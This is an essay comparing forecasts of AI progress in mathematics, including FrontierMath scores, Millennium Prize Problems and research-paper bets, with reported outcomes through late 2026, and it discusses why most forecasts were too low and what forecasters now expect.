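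The AI 2025 survey was much more accurate. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part, and their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an outcome of 40.7%. The participants were not a typical group. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this soonest also predicted higher FrontierMath scores, but their forecasts across the whole survey were about as accurate as everyone else's.

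Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, according to his review of his own record, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

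Even forecasts made a few months ahead were too low. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the best 2026 score on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In February, in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, they put the chance of a score of at least 80% at 13%, and in May Manifold's estimate was still only 16%. By June, traders in another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance at 99%. Epoch AI corrected the test's faulty questions that month, which probably explains part of the jump.

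Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews two predictions about mathematics that the blog made in January. It gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, which AI did in July, and about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and the blog judged the second prediction beaten "in spirit", although some readers doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Mathematics was clearly further ahead of the January predictions than anything else on the list, while organizing a wedding for 100 guests was still far beyond the agents.

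### Predictions about the Millennium problems

Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even very skeptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium problem. This was easy to agree to because hardly anyone expected it to happen soon.

Later forecasts were numerical. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus made predictions on three questions about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) covered the period before July 2025. isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next of the problems to be solved. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*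 (2024) required a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The largest expert panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), had 339 members, and Aigazine gives its figure for 2030.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 | September 2026 |
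| Before July 2025 | 73 on Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| November 2025 | 230 on Metaculus | AI solves the next Millennium problem to fall | 38% | Happened |
| November 2025 | 339 experts | AI solves one or substantially helps to, by 2030 | 20% | September 2026 |
| November 2025 | The same 339 | The same, by 2040 | 60% | September 2026 |
| June 2026 | 17 on Metaculus | AI solves one alone, with a proof in a journal | Median December 2035 | Not yet settled |

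The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel gave a probability of 81% for 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

By the end of November 2026, AI had solved Navier–Stokes and half of the Yang–Mills problem, and Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The experts had given a 20% chance to AI solving, or helping to solve, one such problem by 2030. A single solution wouldn't have shown that their forecast was wrong, but they would presumably have given a much lower chance to all three results in a year.

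A few forecasts were close. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need a year or a year and a half. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, solved the problem 20 months later, slightly after the date he had predicted. In a fictional history from February 2025, the writer L Rudolf L imagined Google DeepMind solving a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

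Clear cases of forecasts that ran far ahead of events are harder to find. One comes from mathematicians and doesn't involve AI. André Weil proved a close relative of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s. As Daniel Litt understands it, people then expected a proof of the original to follow soon, but it took about 80 more years.

### How Daniel Litt's expectations changed

Litt, the algebraic geometer at Toronto, has published his expectations and his reasons several times, so readers can see where they went wrong. In his reaction to the 2025 Olympiad results, quoted by Willison (2025), he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. He pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards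 and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, though he allowed that some might already have been overcome.

In an interview published in January 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that models were at about the level of contest problems. The few open questions they had settled were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad problem. He predicted that in the next ten years AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own, and that at most one would be solved by any means. Eight months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium problems.

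Litt gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years. He based this estimate more on the mathematics than on AI. Weil's theorem concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, with remainders after division by a prime p in place of ordinary numbers. For this equation, the theorem implies that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. When p = 7, there are six solutions, a difference of 1, and 2√7 is about 5.3. The Riemann hypothesis would likewise limit an error to roughly a square root, so many mathematicians hoped to carry Weil's argument over to the whole numbers, but some of its steps make no sense there. Litt thought one of the attempts to replace those steps might succeed, and presumed that a proof would need objects and theories that didn't exist yet.

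He had a low opinion of the models because when he asked them for ideas about open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. In September and October 2025 he found 12 or 13 new papers in his field that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and their style made him think models had written them. This was good evidence about the models of 2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

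Daniel Litt changed his mind about research papers first. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI wouldn't be able to match the best papers of 2025 by 2030. He offered three-to-one odds, which implies a 25% chance of losing, and in the January interview he still thought 25% was only slightly too low. In February, after the first round of First Proof, he wrote that he now expected to lose (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

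Other mathematicians were also cautious that spring. According to OpenAI's summary of a March event, Terence Tao discussed how AI could help with the "long tail" of lesser problems, especially where checking is easy, but said that frontier research still depended on human judgment and creativity. That was a fair description of the results before the unit distance proof, which came two months later.

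Tao had considered the question on a 2015 panel with Maxim Kontsevich and other leading mathematicians. *Tao, Kontsevich and others on HLAI in math*, an online discussion of the panel, notes that Kontsevich already thought computers might soon match human mathematicians. He apparently reached this view by reasoning alone, since there was almost no progress to extrapolate from.

### Why most forecasts were too low

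Some forecasters hadn't looked at past trends. Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu once bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones, which included Olympiad gold, would occur by the end of 2025 (Manifold, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*). One of them later admitted on Manifold to not having realized that they would probably lose unless progress slowed a lot. Besiroglu had changed sides by the time of the bet with Litt.

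Others did extrapolate, but they had to choose between two trends because progress had sped up in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the slower trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

FrontierMath scores must have been especially confusing in August 2025, when Todd joined the panel. The best score had risen little since o3's 25% the previous December, and it was only 29% in October. A rise to 32% by the end of 2026 would have seemed a reasonable forecast to someone watching the scores. Most of the rise in 2025 came in the last three months of the year.

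This also makes the accurate median in the AI 2025 survey less impressive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after OpenAI had announced o3's result. They only had to predict a rise from 24% to about 40% in a year, whereas anyone who answered earlier had to start from 2%. The median forecast would also have looked much too high if the survey had ended in October.

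Another mistake was to treat test scores as if they rose in a straight line. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to track the odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. On FrontierMath the odds rose by a factor of about 2.2 during 2025, from 0.32 to 0.69. Another rise by the same factor would have given a score of 60% at the end of 2026, almost twice Todd's forecast.

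The errors in the test explain part of the remaining gap. If a third of the questions were impossible to get right, the best models' score on the rest rose from 36% to 61% during 2025. The same growth in the odds would have taken it to about 81% by the end of 2026, but the actual score was 94% by September. By this rough calculation, a forecaster who used odds and knew about the errors would still have predicted too low a score, because progress sped up.

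Forecasts about open problems missed for a different reason. Todd expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and producing new insights. Litt did too, and he had a good argument. A model that has memorized the literature can often look up a fact that a person would have to discover, so a question that tests a person's reasoning may only test a model's knowledge. Epoch AI had evidence for this. Its question writers had rated each FrontierMath problem for the background knowledge, length of calculation and creativity it needed. Models did worse on problems with high ratings for the first two, but the creativity rating made no difference to their scores.

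The argument may well have been right about the test and still have led to the wrong forecast. It didn't establish how many open problems a model could solve with wide knowledge, persistence and only modest creativity. Litt thought there might be a huge number, because only a handful of people have time to think about most questions, and in that case AI would bring "a huge advance". But he knew of very few famous conjectures with short proofs, which suggested that mathematicians had already solved the easy ones. The five-page solution of the invariant subspace problem is an exception.

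Famous problems had also received less attention than outsiders might suppose. In May 2026, six months before the proof, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

It is hard to tell whether people who blamed scarce data or the difficulty of checking proofs made worse forecasts than others. Litt mentioned both obstacles, and his ten-year forecast failed within a year. But the median forecast among AI researchers was off by 28 years, and Todd, who expected every main driver of progress to continue, gave a probability of only 7%. Yang and colleagues, who made the fullest case for the two obstacles, recommended a way around them but set no dates.

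People who thought checking was the main obstacle had reason to expect mathematics to move quickly once someone removed it. The results on Planned Obsolescence's list fit this, since a computer can check a proof but not a wedding plan. If those people made a mistake, it was to assume that the obstacle would last. Litt's January interview has the same pattern, in that his explanation has held up much better than his dates. He said the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months, and that he wouldn't be surprised to see good mathematical research once they could do software projects on that scale.

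### What people expect next

In September, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody could predict where mathematics would be even three months later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared two months after he wrote this.

Three Millennium problems are still fully open, along with half of a fourth:

- **P versus NP** asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.
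- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture** says how to tell, from a relative of the zeta function, whether an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions.
- **The Hodge conjecture** says, roughly, which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes that such equations also define.
- **The mass gap** is the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem.

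In January, Litt said that there seemed to be no ideas for proving the Hodge conjecture, and that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer was similar. A lack of ideas is weaker evidence of difficulty than it used to be, because mathematicians were also missing the main idea for the Riemann hypothesis. The form of the problem may also matter. A single counterexample could settle the Hodge conjecture, as one flow settled Navier–Stokes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but proving it would require ruling out every possible fast algorithm.

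The prizes will come much later than the proofs, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait after publication. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that Perelman's solution of the Poincaré conjecture took more than seven years to win its prize. On December 4 the institute called the unhurried pace of evaluation "valuable" and said that the path from Alpöge's announcement to rigorous human understanding would be arduous (Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026)). A forecast that depends on publication or a prize, like the Metaculus median of December 2035, can therefore look reasonable for years after the mathematics is finished.

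The best published odds for research papers come from the market on Litt's bet. In April 2026, traders gave a 63% chance that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) requires the AI to work without detailed mathematical guidance and to spend no more than $100,000 on computation per paper. That estimate predates the unit distance proof, so it is probably too low now. The rough cost estimates for OpenAI's October release are well below the limit, even with failed attempts included. Litt will judge the result, and he has said that AI must be able to produce such papers repeatedly.

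Theory-building is much harder to forecast, because it is unclear what would count. In January, Litt said he would look for signs such as an interesting new definition, a conjecture that reveals a new phenomenon, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. One test he suggested for a new idea is to wait five years and count the results other people have proved with it. The "polynomial method", for example, first appeared in the solution of one problem over finite fields and then became very influential. By this test, nobody could confirm before 2031 that a model had produced an important technique in 2026.

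Litt also doubted the models because mathematicians get to know a new object by playing with it for months, working out examples and special cases until an intuition forms. A model can read Peter Scholze's paper on "Gestalten", a new kind of space he is developing, but in Litt's view it could become familiar with these objects only if developers trained a new model. In September 2026, after the unit distance result, Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, still listed intuition, theory-building and choosing the right questions as weaknesses of the models. Litt expects to be doing his best work in five years, using these tools.

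Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster change, and mathematics is a large part of the reason. Early in 2026, he thought AI was at least most of a decade away from surpassing human experts. He now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, which would include inventing theories. He points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium problem in 2026. He expects AI to get there by first automating AI research, which resembles the mathematics models are already good at. The improved AI would then acquire the abilities today's models lack.

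People who expect slower progress reject the second of these steps. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives only a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself that dramatically without much more computing power or data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. If he is right, models could keep solving famous problems for more than a decade while people still supply most of the new theories. The record of forecasts since 2021 is a reason to lean toward earlier dates, but nearly all of them concerned test scores and existing problems, so they are weak evidence about how soon a model will invent a theory.
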